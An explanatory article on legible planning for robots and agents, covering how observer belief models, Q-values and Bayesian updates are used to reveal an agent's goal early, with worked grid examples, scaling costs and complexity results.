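# Scaling legible policies to large goal spaces and learned agents

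## What a legible policy is and how it is computed

A legible policy is a rule for choosing actions that lets an observer infer an agent's goal early and confidently. The idea comes from human–robot interaction, where a person sharing a workspace with a machine often has to act before the machine has finished. If a robot hand moves straight towards one of two neighbouring objects, its human partner may not be able to tell which one it is reaching for until the last few centimetres. Curving the path away from the other object reveals the target sooner but makes the reach slightly longer. Researchers have since applied the idea to block stacking, driving and teams of agents.

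Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer an agent's true goal from its behaviour. Because it depends on both the agent and the observer, computing it requires a model of each.

### The agent, its goals and its observer

The standard model of the agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. For example, if each step has a reward of −1, entering either of two equally long corridors to the same room has the same Q-value,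 and taking a detour has a Q-value lower by its extra length.

Each goal has its own MDP. The MDPs share the same map and moves but have different rewards, so every action in every state has one Q-value per goal. The candidate goals are those the observer is assumed to consider possible, and the true goal is the one the agent is pursuing. The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate and updates these probabilities while watching the agent. The observer's belief is the current set of probabilities.

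The planner cannot directly access the observer's beliefs, so it uses an observer model, which is a set of assumptions about which goals the observer considers possible, how likely the observer thought each one was at the start, and what behaviour the observer expects under each. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe this as a second-order theory of mind. The robot estimates what the observer believes the robot's goal to be, and this estimate can be wrong even when the robot's model of its own task is perfect.

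### Legible and predictable motion

In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, which earlier work had tended to conflate. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the fuller account. Motion is predictable when it matches what someone who knows a collaborator's goal expects to see, and legible when it lets someone watching infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Similarly, a diary written in someone's usual scrawl is predictable to their friends, while a note written more carefully for another reader is legible.

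The two properties coincide when only one goal explains a movement. A movement can have one property without the other when goals lie close together, because the efficient paths to those goals are then the same for a while.

Both properties have a numerical form. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as path length, and the most predictable path is simply the cheapest one. The legibility score is a weighted average, over the course of the movement, of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal:

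Legibility(path) = Σₜ f(t) · P(true goal | path up to time t) / Σₜ f(t)

The weight f(t) is larger at the start than at the end, so a path scores higher for revealing its goal early than late. The original formula uses integrals where this version uses sums. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) still use this score as the definition that their own measure approximates. For plans made of discrete steps, Persiani and Hellström use the same construction, averaging over the first step, the first two steps, and so on, with weights that sum to one.

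Legibility differs from explicability and from explanation after the fact. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) define explicability in *Explicability?* as how closely a plan matches what the observer expects for a goal the observer already knows, whereas legibility reduces doubt about which goal the agent is pursuing. A legible agent communicates through its choices rather than through an explicit message afterwards.

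### From Q-values to a legible action

*Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) sets out the whole calculation for MDPs. The first step is to solve the task by ordinary planning, once for each candidate goal, and keep the optimal Q-values.

The next step turns Q-values into expected behaviour. The observer model treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions exponentially more often. For a goal g, the probability of action a in state s is

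π(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability gathers on the best ones. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that β describes the observer too. A low value can stand for a person who cannot tell apart two strategies of similar cost.

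Bayes' rule then updates the belief after each observed action:

new belief in g = old belief in g × π(a | s, g) / (the same product summed over all candidate goals)

If actions change the world differently under different goals, the product also includes the transition probabilities. They cancel when they are the same for every goal.

The evidence for this observer model comes largely from one body of psychology research. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a small maze towards one of three marked letters. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each letter was to be the destination. Across 99 clips, a model built from the Boltzmann and Bayes steps closely matched the average ratings. Both the model's ratings and the participants' stayed split while a path served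 two goals equally, then shifted towards one goal once the path passed an obstacle.

That is good evidence, with two qualifications. The participants saw a list of goals and were told that each dot was heading for one of them, so the experiment supports the arithmetic of the update but does not show where a person's list of goals comes from outside a laboratory. Also, the best-fitting version allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, while the update in legible planning usually holds the goal fixed.

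The last step is to choose actions. Miura and Zilberstein add the observer's belief to the state and set the reward to the negative distance between that belief and certainty in the true goal. The agent plans to maximize total reward over the whole run, since an action that reveals little may lead to a state where the next one reveals a lot. This planning problem is harder than an ordinary MDP because the belief depends on everything the observer has seen so far.

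Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, later generalised the construction into the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), whose reward can be any function of the state, the action and the assumed belief. The same model produces deceptive behaviour if the reward favours belief in a false goal. A simpler alternative is the policy-legible MDP (PoLMDP), from *Guess what I'm doing* (2022), which scores each action for legibility in its current state. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes this score as independent of anything that happened before the current state.

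### Two goals on an open grid

In this example, a robot starts at (0,0) on an open grid and can move north, south, east or west at a cost of 1 per step. Goal A is at (−2,4) and goal B is at (2,4). The observer initially considers both goals equally likely, β is 1, and the true goal is A.

Each goal is six steps away. A step north moves the robot closer to both, so its Q-value is −6 for either goal. A step west also has a Q-value of −6 for A, but its Q-value for B is −8 because the robot would have to undo the step, making the route eight steps long. The same reasoning gives the Q-values of the other two actions.

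| First step | Q-value for A | Q-value for B | Probability under A | Probability under B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | −6 | −6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| West | −6 | −8 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| East | −8 | −6 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| South | −8 | −8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Under each goal, two actions are worth −6 and two are worth −8. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 makes each better action e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as each worse one, which gives probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.06. By Bayes' rule, the belief in A is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.06), or about 0.88, after a step west and still 0.50 after a step north. A legible robot therefore goes west, while a robot that considers only path length has no reason to prefer either step.

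The gap persists for most of the journey. If the robot goes west twice and then north four times, the belief in A is 0.88, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99 after the first four steps and above 0.99 after the last two. If it goes north first, the belief stays at 0.50 for four steps, then rises to 0.88 and 0.98 on the last two. With weights that fall evenly from 6 on the first step to 1 on the last, the legibility score is about 0.96 for the first route and 0.56 for the second. Both routes take six steps, so in this case the robot can be more legible without taking a longer route.

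The most efficient policy is often not the most legible one. In Miura and Zilberstein's blocks example, the goal is to stack lettered blocks so that they spell either ARMS or RAMS. Unstacking the S is an efficient first move for ARMS, but it is also efficient for RAMS, so it doesn't reveal the goal. The most legible policy for ARMS first puts R on top of A. RAMS then takes more moves to reach, which makes it less believable as the goal.

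A planner rewarded only for the observer's belief can also do things that look absurd. Suppose that the robot on the grid has reached (−2,0), directly below A. North is now the only efficient move toward A, but a step south, away from both goals, raises the modelled belief in A by the same amount. If the goal is A, the one good action has probability 0.71 and each of the three bad ones has about 0.10. If the goal is B, there are two good actions, north and east, with probability 0.44 each, and each bad one has 0.06. A step north and a step south are therefore each 1.6 times as likely from a robot heading for A as from one heading for B.

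It seems unlikely that a person would reason like that, but the effect also appears in published work. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, a step south has a probability of about 0.08 under the true goal and 0.05 under the other, so the most legible policy begins with a detour south. The effect comes from normalising over single actions. If the observer instead compares the cost of the whole path, counting the steps so far plus the lowest-cost completion, a step either way from (−2,0) leaves the belief at 0.98. This is close to how Dragan and Srinivasa model the inference.

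Designers therefore limit how much an agent may sacrifice for legibility. Miura and Zilberstein note that a maximally legible policy can be arbitrarily worse at the underlying task, and they propose limiting how much value the agent may give up at each step. On the grid, a limit of zero rules out the step south but still permits the opening step west. Dragan and Srinivasa arrived at a similar limit through user studies. They found that a robot often had to depart from the expected path to convey its intent, but that departing beyond a threshold confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing. Their planner therefore keeps the path's cost within a fixed amount of the cost of the path the observer would expect.

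Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, build the compromise into the Q-values. They add to each action's Q-value α times the logarithm of the probability that the observer would assign to the agent's true policy after that action. On the grid, with α = 1, west scores −6.13 and north −6.69, while south is much lower at −8.69.

The test agent walks through tunnels and prefers floor cells of one colour out of four. Raising α from 0 to 5 increased measured legibility from 0.30 to 0.51 but reduced the success rate, the rate of completing a tunnel without hitting an obstacle, from 0.99 to 0.87. Raising α to only 0.5 achieved most of the legibility gain, reaching 0.44, with a small drop in the success rate to 0.96.

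### Four inputs

The numbers in the table depend on four things that the designer must supply: a list of goals, a solution of the task for each goal, a model of the observer, and which goal is the true one. On the grid, changing any of these changes the answer.

Legibility is always relative to a list of candidate goals. If a third candidate, C, is added at (−6,0), again with equal priors, a step west points mainly to C, whose probability rises to 0.59, while A's is only 0.36. A step north raises A's probability to 0.45. The legible first step therefore changes from west to north, although the robot, its position and its goal are the same. Published demonstrations tend to use few candidates: two words in the blocks example, two objects in the reaching task that Shi and colleagues use, and four colours in the tunnels.

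On an open grid, counting steps is enough to solve the task for each goal, so this part of the computation is easy to overlook. If a long wall fills the row above the robot from x = −1 leftwards, a step west leads into a dead end. The shortest routes from (0,0) still take six steps, but a step west is now a mistake for either goal and raises the belief in A to 0.62, no more than a step north does. Working this out means solving the maze separately for A and B, because the Boltzmann rule requires optimal Q-values for every combination of state, action and candidate goal.

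In the observer model, the belief in A after a step west is 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 0.25 and 0.98 for β = 2. If the observer initially thinks B is nine times as likely as A, a step west at β = 1 raises the belief in A only to 0.45. The form of the rule also matters. The planner in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility* scores each goal by dividing the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. After a step west, this ratio is 1 for A and 6/8 for B. Applying the same kind of exponential to these ratios, with a temperature of 1, gives a belief in A of 0.56. All of these settings are guesses about a person rather than facts about the robot, and if a guess is wrong, the policy may be legible under the model but not to that person.

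The true goal seems the least demanding of the four, since in most of this work somebody types it in. It is still needed to choose the action, because the same table applies to a robot bound for B, which should go east. The goal must also correspond to an entry on the observer's list, although Chakraborti and colleagues allow the goal itself to be absent from the list. For example, a robot sent to fetch a particular mug can still be legible to someone who is wondering only which room it is going to.

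## The cost of each additional goal

A legible planner has to work out what an efficient agent would do under every goal on the observer's list, so each extra goal adds work. Published tests have used short lists. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) covers an observer who sees what kind of action the agent takes but not which object it handles. *A Network Flow Interpretation of Robust Goal Legibility in Path Finding* (Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for computing paths for groups of robots. *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments* (Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues, 2024) extends that method to floors where the observer misses some movements. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*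 (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) gives the OAMDP an observer with a similarly partial view.

| Study | Year | Domain | Candidate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 2019 | Block stacking, parcel logistics, delivery driving | 3 |
| Miura and Zilberstein | 2021 | OAMDP test problems | 2 |
| Persiani and Hellström | 2021 | Nine standard planning domains | 4 |
| Bernardini and colleagues | 2022 | Grids of 30 by 30 cells | 2 to 8 |
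| *Guess what I'm doing* | 2022 | Mazes (PoLMDP) | 3 to 10 |
| Bernardini and colleagues | 2024 | Partially observable grids of 30 by 30 cells | 2 to 8 |
| Lepers and colleagues | 2025 | Partially observable mazes | 3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 2025 | Reaching with a robot arm (diffusion model) | 2 |
| *The Mirror Agent Model* | 2026 | Coloured tunnels (deep Q-network) | 4 |

The longest list in the table has ten goals. Kulkarni and colleagues generated five for each problem but used only three in their legibility runs. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility* is listed under 2021 because it comes from a planning and robotics workshop that year, although the copy now available is from 2026. Short lists also make demonstrations clearer, so the table shows how many goals researchers have tried, not necessarily how many a computer could handle.

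### How the work grows

Planners built on MDPs store one Q-value for every combination of state, action and goal, so each additional goal adds one Q-value per state-action pair. A maze of 75 by 75 cells has 5,625 states. With five actions (four moves and staying put), one goal requires 28,125 Q-values and ten goals require 281,250. If every cell is a possible goal, the table has 5,625 × 5 × 5,625 entries, or about 158 million.

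At eight bytes per entry, the table takes up about 1.3 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. The computation needed to fill it is also manageable. If moves always succeed, a single search outwards from a goal gives the distance to it from every cell, so 5,625 quick searches are enough. If moves sometimes fail, each goal takes repeated passes over all the states, but the total computation still grows only in proportion to the number of goals. Solving the task for each goal therefore doesn't explain why maze tests stop at ten goals.

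Lepers and colleagues point out that an OAMDP needs a separate MDP for each possible goal, while their model needs only one. But that one MDP is as large as the separate ones combined, because their model makes the goal a hidden part of the state. A maze with 5,625 cells and 5,625 possible goals becomes one MDP with 31.6 million states. With five actions, both approaches need 158 million state-action entries.

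The problem gets much worse when a goal consists of several facts. In a blocks problem, the goal might be that A is on B, B is on C and C is on D. Four blocks can form 24 different single towers, each a possible goal, and ten blocks can form 3,628,800. The number of states also grows, because the blocks may stand in any number of towers along the way. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, and ten have about 59 million. A full table of state and goal pairs therefore has 1,752 entries for four blocks and more than 200 trillion for ten, before counting actions.

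The same multiplication occurs wherever a goal has independent parts. If a ferry must deliver nine cars and each could go to any of five ports, there are 5⁹ possible goals, or nearly two million. Goals of that size are common in planning research. In the ferry problems that Persiani and Hellström used, the average goal contained 8.9 facts. Their test supplied a list of four goals, so the planner didn't have to consider all the possible ones.

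Puzzles like these also have too many states for a table, so planners search for individual plans instead. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner looks for a plan whose visible traces, by the end, are compatible with at most a set number of goals. This is a looser aim than revealing the goal early. In block stacking, the planner took 214 seconds on average, compared with about one second for an ordinary optimal plan. It took 248 seconds compared with 8 in the logistics problems, and 186 compared with 1.5 in the driving problems. These averages exclude problems that hit a 20-minute limit. Between 6 and 11 of the 50 problems in each domain hit that limit when the team ran its legible and goal-hiding planners.

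The search spends some of that time estimating the distance to each goal at every step. It spends much of the rest tracking every state that the partially informed observer might consider possible. The figures show that legible planning can be slow with only three goals, but not how much time each additional goal adds.

### Legible plans from an ordinary planner

Persiani and Hellström make it much easier to see how much work each additional goal adds. They wanted a method that works with existing planning software, so they wrote their tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL file lists the facts that can be true, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. Given this file, a starting state and a goal, a planner searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that makes the goal's facts true.

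The method first uses a diverse planner to generate k different plans for the true goal. The planner finds a plan, forbids it, and searches again until it has k of them. The legible plan is the best of these from the observer's point of view, so a larger k means a wider search.

Next, the method uses the cost ratio described earlier to work out what an observer would believe after each step of each plan. The difficult part is finding the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. Suppose the observer has seen a robot pick up R and put it on A. The method adds two artificial facts to the task. The first becomes true when the robot picks up R. The second becomes true when the robot puts R on A, provided the first is already true. Adding the second fact to the goal forces an ordinary planner, with no model of the observer, to include both actions in the right order, though it may insert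 others between them.

The method then scores each plan by its average legibility over all the steps, minus a length penalty of γ times the plan's length, where the designer chooses γ. It keeps the plan with the highest score.

Every step of every plan thus requires solving one constrained planning problem per goal. With 200 plans of 20 steps each, that means evaluating 4,000 partial plans, which takes 16,000 planning calls for four goals and 4 million for 1,000 goals. Computing the unconstrained costs adds only one call per goal. Persiani and Hellström don't report running times, but if each call took a second, choosing one plan would take about four and a half hours with four goals and 46 days with 1,000.

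The tests covered nine domains with ten random problems in each, and the true goal was picked at random from four candidates. The next table compares the chosen plan with the most efficient one when k is 200 and the observer sees everything. A legibility gain of 2 means the chosen plan scored twice as high, and a cost of 2 means it was twice as long.

| Domain | Legibility gain, γ = 0 | Cost, γ = 0 | Legibility gain, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
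|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Lifts | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How much legibility a longer plan gains depends mostly on the domain. On the campus problems, a plan 10% longer was 32% more legible. On the grid, a plan 35% longer was only 3% more legible, and in intrusion detection the method found nothing better than the efficient plan. The two largest gains, in blocks and logistics, are the least convincing, because the planner found loops of actions it could repeat to raise the modelled belief, the same kind of fault as the step south in the grid example. A γ of 0.01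 removed most of the extra length in logistics but left the blocks plans two and a half times as long as necessary. A γ of 0.1 removed almost all of the legibility gain along with the extra length.

A wider search didn't always help. Without a penalty for length, raising k from 50 to 200 plans increased the average legibility gain from 1.31 to 1.54, but it also increased the average cost from 1.36 to 2.09. With the length penalty γ at 0.01, the gain was 1.13 for 50 plans, 1.18 for 100 and 1.16 for 200. With that penalty, a designer short of time could stop at 50 plans and get nearly the same gain as 200 with a quarter of the planning calls.

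Persiani and Hellström also simulated observers who miss part of a plan by deleting between 20% and 80% of the actions and their details before computing the observer's belief. With no length penalty, the gain in logistics fell steadily from 3.08 with nothing missing to 1.15 with 80% missing. In blocks it rose to 3.03 at 20% and then fell to 1.59. In intrusion detection it rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.17 at 60%. Each gain compares two plans as seen by the same observer, so a higher gain doesn't mean an observer who sees less understands more.

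The differences probably arise because an incomplete record of actions fits more plans, which makes every goal look more plausible at once. Persiani and Hellström hypothesize that legible planning holds up better where some actions serve only one goal, since even an incomplete record can include one of those actions. They conclude that the effect is hard to predict. They always used four candidate goals, so the results don't show whether the gains would persist with more.

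### Reusing work and skipping goals

Most of those 4 million calls are avoidable, though each way of avoiding them relies on an assumption. The safest way is to cache the Q-values for each goal, which don't depend on which other goals are on the list or which one is true. A planner can compute them once and reuse them for any true goal, any prior and any β, so adding an eleventh goal to a list of ten requires solving for only one more goal. This works only if the map stays the same, because a new wall can change the Q-values for every goal.

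In the PDDL method, caching helps when plans start with the same steps. If all 200 plans shared their first ten steps, there would be 2,010 different partial plans instead of 4,000. That roughly halves the number of calls, but with 1,000 goals the method would still need about 2 million.

Much more computation can be saved when the observer sees every action and actions are deterministic. The cost of the best plan that begins with the observed actions is then the cost of those actions plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the agent's present state. In a maze, one search from each goal gives the lowest cost of reaching it from every cell, so 1,000 goals need 1,000 searches. Persiani and Hellström can't use this method directly because they allow for actions that the observer missed, so a plan containing the observed actions may include others in between and pass through different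 states.

Landmarks remove the need to run a planner for each partial plan. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, a robot must hold R at some point before it can put R on A. Software can find the landmarks for each goal once and then score the goal by the share of them that the agent has achieved. For 1,000 goals, this replaces 4 million planning calls with 1,000 rounds of landmark-finding and many counts of achieved landmarks. Persiani and Hellström took their nine domains from a dataset by Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, who proposed landmark-based goal recognition in 2017, but didn't adopt the technique.

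Landmarks help only if they differ between goals and the agent reaches them early. On the open grid from the previous section, many routes lead to A and many to B, and neither goal has an intermediate cell that all its routes share. Counting visited landmarks would therefore leave the two goals tied until the robot arrived, even though a single step west is already good evidence for A.

Another option is to drop goals that have become unlikely. This assumes that a dropped goal won't become plausible again and that the dropped goals have a negligible combined probability. The second assumption is easy to overlook when the list is long. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 goals have a probability of 0.05% each. Together they account for 49% of the observer's belief. If the true goal has a probability of 40%, dropping them raises the modelled figure to 78%. The planner would conclude that it had conveyed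 its goal when the observer still saw a 60% chance that the goal was a different one.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares the intended goal with only one rival. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot that also acts on its own guess about what the person wants, so the robot has to choose legible actions in real time. An action's score is its probability under the inferred goal divided by its probability under the most confusable rival. The score is fast enough to use at every step because it doesn't require evaluating whole trajectories. The robot still has to check every goal to find that rival, so computation grows with the number of goals, but each check needs only one action's probability.

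The drawback of this shortcut is that the score does not depend on the number of rivals. On the grid, a step west scores 7.4, which corresponds to a belief in A of 0.88 if B is the only rival. With 100 rivals just like B, the score is still 7.4, but the belief in A is only 0.07.

### Distances in place of plans

For agents that move through space, a formula can often replace the planner. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, plan routes for robots that want some observers to recognise their destination and others not to. They use Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model, in which the cost of the path so far counts equally for every goal and therefore cancels. The belief in goal G after the robot has moved from its start S to position Q is then

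P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(cost from S to G − cost from Q to G)

so a goal gains probability when the robot gets closer to it. On the grid, a step west brings A from six steps away to five and moves B from six to seven. The belief in A is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or 0.88, which matches the Boltzmann calculation.

Yammanuru and colleagues choose a cost for which the best path is always a straight line at constant speed, so the cost to any goal can be calculated directly from its position. Evaluating 200 paths of 20 steps against 1,000 goals still takes 4 million calculations, but each takes only a little arithmetic, so a computer can do them all in well under a second.

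This assumes that the simple formula gives the distance the observer has in mind. In the earlier example with a wall, a formula that leaves out the wall puts the belief in A at 0.88 after a step west into the dead end. Both goals are actually seven steps away, so using the real distances puts the belief at 0.50. Which answer is right depends on what the observer knows. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander has a map without the obstacles the robot has found, so the formula without walls is a better model of that commander.

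Researchers on goal recognition reached a similar result from the observer's side. As Bernardini and colleagues recount, Ramírez and Geffner showed how to recognise goals with a standard planner by comparing the optimal plan that fits the observations with the optimal plan that doesn't, which takes two planning calls per goal. Masters and Sardina then proved that, for navigation, the start and the present location are enough to rank the goals in the same order, regardless of the path taken between them. If the distances are stored in advance, an observer can look them up to rank the goals.

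Masters and Sardina also showed how to calculate a radius around each goal within which that goal is sure to be the most probable. The radius depends only on the distances from the start to the goals and between the goals. On the grid, A and B are both six steps from the start and four steps from each other. If the goals start out equally likely, the formula above makes A the most probable goal at any point less than (6 + 4 − 6) / 2 = 2 steps from it. A planner could stop working on legibility once the robot is within this radius. For 1,000 goals, it would need about 500,000 distances between pairs of goals, but it would have to compute them only once.

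### Planning all the paths together

The methods so far compare one true goal with the others. Bernardini and colleagues instead plan the paths to all destinations together. In their setting, identical robots enter a building at one point and travel to different rooms, for example to inspect a factory for fires. A supervisor glances at a robot now and then and wants to know where it is going. The planner chooses one path for each destination beforehand and gives the whole set to the robots and the supervisor.

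The legibility delay measures legibility as the number of consecutive moves that the supervisor has to see before being certain of the destination. The supervisor may start watching at any point on the route. A delay of one means that no two paths share a move, so any single move identifies the destination.

Finding such paths is a standard problem in network flow, the mathematics of sending as much as possible through a network with limited capacity. The planner adds an imaginary end point connected to every destination and limits each link to one unit. It then calculates the largest flow from the entrance to the end point. If that flow equals the number of destinations, it can be split into one path to each destination, with no two paths sharing a move. One calculation finds all the paths, and fast methods for it have existed since the 1950s.

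A delay of one is often impossible. A cell on a grid has at most four exits, so five destinations can't all have separate first moves. The planner then tries a delay of two, then three, and so on. For each delay, it builds a new network whose links represent sequences of that many moves instead of single moves. Two paths that share no link in this network share no such sequence in the building, so the same flow calculation works.

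These new networks take a long time to build because they are large. An open grid of 30 by 30 cells has 3,480 single moves between neighbouring cells and about 13,600 sequences of two moves, and each further move multiplies the number by almost four. In the worst case, the time to build a network grows with the square of the number of sequences in the previous one. Extra goals therefore add computation time mainly by forcing a longer delay.

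Bernardini and colleagues tested the method on 30-by-30 grids with two, four, six or eight destinations and obstacles in 10%, 30% or 50% of the cells. The delay rose with the number of destinations and the share of obstacles. The grids with 30% obstacles took longest to solve. Those with 10% usually had short delays, and those with 50% had few possible paths.

A shorter delay can also require longer routes. In one example, four destinations lie beyond an entrance with three exits. One exit costs 100 units, and every other move costs one. The delay is two with an unlimited budget, four with a total budget of 120 for the four paths, and five with a total budget of 100. In the grid tests, for a given delay, the paths' total cost exceeded the minimum by more when there were more destinations.

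The 2024 version allows for moves that the supervisor can't see, for instance when part of the floor has no sensors. Bernardini and colleagues ran 300 problems in each of 36 categories, again on 30 by 30 grids with up to eight destinations. In most categories the average delay was four moves or fewer. The hardest categories, with obstacles in 30% of the cells and only 30% of moves visible, took roughly a hundred to a thousand times as long to solve as the rest.

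These guarantees depend on an unusual observer, a supervisor who looks up the observed moves in a table supplied by the planner instead of inferring anything from what would be efficient. The paths can therefore work as a code. Bernardini and colleagues give an example in which two destinations lie at the end of the same long corridor. If both robots walk straight down it, the supervisor has to see six moves to tell them apart. If one of them repeatedly steps back and forth, three moves are enough, but someone without the table wouldn't know what the strange movement meant.

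The robots also have to be interchangeable, start from the same place and keep to their assigned paths. Adding a destination can change the paths to all the others. *Goal Legibility and Recognition for Anonymous Multi-Agent Pathfinding Systems*, a doctoral thesis from 2025, reduces the computation by assuming that the supervisor watches each robot from the moment it enters. Only the first part of each path then has to be distinctive, and the robot can take the most efficient route for the rest.

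## The cost of tracking the observer's belief

Once the planner has the Q-values for every goal, it must choose actions under a reward that depends on the observer's belief. This step can take far more computation than finding the Q-values.

The usual way to solve an MDP is value iteration. It stores one number per state, the best total reward available from there on, and repeatedly recalculates that number from each action's immediate reward and the numbers stored for the states the action leads to. One number per state is enough because future rewards don't depend on how the agent reached the state.

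A reward for legibility breaks that condition. On the two-goal grid from the first section, when a robot walks two steps west from (0,0) to (−2,0), the observer's modelled belief in A reaches 0.98. A robot that starts at (−2,0) has the same moves available, but the observer's belief is still 0.50, so its next step can raise that belief much more. Even with a fixed starting point, the observer's belief can differ between visits to the same cell. If the first robot steps south from (−2,0) and comes back, the probability the observer gives to the other goal falls from 1.8% to 0.7%, because each of those moves is 1.6 times as likely for a robot heading for A as for one heading for the other goal.

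A planner can restore the condition by storing more than the state. If it stores the whole history, with four possible moves per step, there are about a million histories after ten steps and about 1.1 trillion after twenty. With a Bayesian observer, storing the state and the current belief is enough, because Bayes' rule updates the belief using only the previous belief and the latest action. The planner can use one value for all histories that end in the same state with the same belief.

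The number of reachable state-belief pairs can still be large, and the standard method for limiting the agent's loss of value over a whole run needs a variable for every reachable pair. Miura and Zilberstein therefore limit the loss at each step instead.

### The observer-aware MDP

The OAMDP adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a finite set of types, which can be goals, intentions or capabilities, and a function B that turns any history into a belief over those types. With a reward R that depends on this belief, the agent maximises the expected value of

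Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ, B(hₜ))

where hₜ is the history up to time t, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below one.

In principle B can be any rule, but an arbitrary rule would need a separate entry for every history, so Miura and Zilberstein prove their main results for a Bayesian observer. This observer has a table of how likely each action and next state are for each type and state. The Boltzmann rule is one way to fill in the table.

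An OAMDP resembles a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which an agent that can't see the full state plans using its own beliefs about it. In an OAMDP, the belief belongs to the observer. Many POMDP solvers rely on rewards that are linear in the belief, which let them represent the value of every belief with a limited set of flat surfaces. Those solvers don't apply to an OAMDP with a nonlinear reward, such as the negative distance from certainty. Lepers and colleagues add that the best achievable value can jump when the belief changes slightly, so a planner can't assume that similar beliefs have similar values.

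The OAMDP already simplifies a harder model, the interactive POMDP, in which each agent maintains beliefs about how the other agents think, including what they think about that agent. Miura and Zilberstein derive the OAMDP from it by assuming that the observer only watches, the planner knows how the observer reasons, and both see everything that happens.

### What the hardness results prove

Miura and Zilberstein proved in 2021 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer has a policy that reaches a target value in a given number of steps, where the policy may use the whole history. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with problem size, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and researchers know of no polynomial-time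 method for any PSPACE-complete problem.

The problem is in PSPACE if the number of steps isn't enormous compared with the size of the problem and the reward takes little memory to calculate. The possible outcomes of a policy form a tree, with a branch for each thing that might happen at each step. A computer can work through the tree one branch at a time, reusing the same memory.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE by showing that a planner for OAMDPs could also decide whether quantified Boolean formulas are true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. For example, one such formula is "for every x₁ and every x₂, there is an x₃ such that x₃ equals x₁", where each variable is either true or false. This formula is true because setting x₃ to the value of x₁ always works.

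In the construction, the agent goes through the formula's variables in order, moving to state tᵢ if variable i is true and to fᵢ if it is false. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable, while each "for every" variable is set at random with equal odds. The agent's state records only the latest variable's value, so the earlier values have to be stored somewhere else.

Miura and Zilberstein store the variables' values in the observer's belief. They create one type for each variable and fill in the observer's table so that an agent of type i has zero probability of entering fᵢ. If the agent enters fᵢ, Bayes' rule sets the belief in type i to zero; otherwise that belief stays above zero. Another type shows when the agent has settled all the variables, and a dummy type ensures that the beliefs can always add up to one. At the end, the types that still have nonzero probability determine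 the value of each variable, and the reward is 1 if these values make the formula true.

A policy therefore has an expected reward of 1 exactly when it satisfies the formula for every random outcome. In the example, suppose the agent has reached t₂ and must choose x₃. Its position shows that x₂ is true but not whether x₁ is. A policy that uses only the state will copy x₁ correctly half the time and average a reward of 0.5, while a policy that also uses the belief averages 1. With 20 variables, there are over a million possible patterns of zero and non-zero beliefs, and in the worst case the planner may need a different plan for each.

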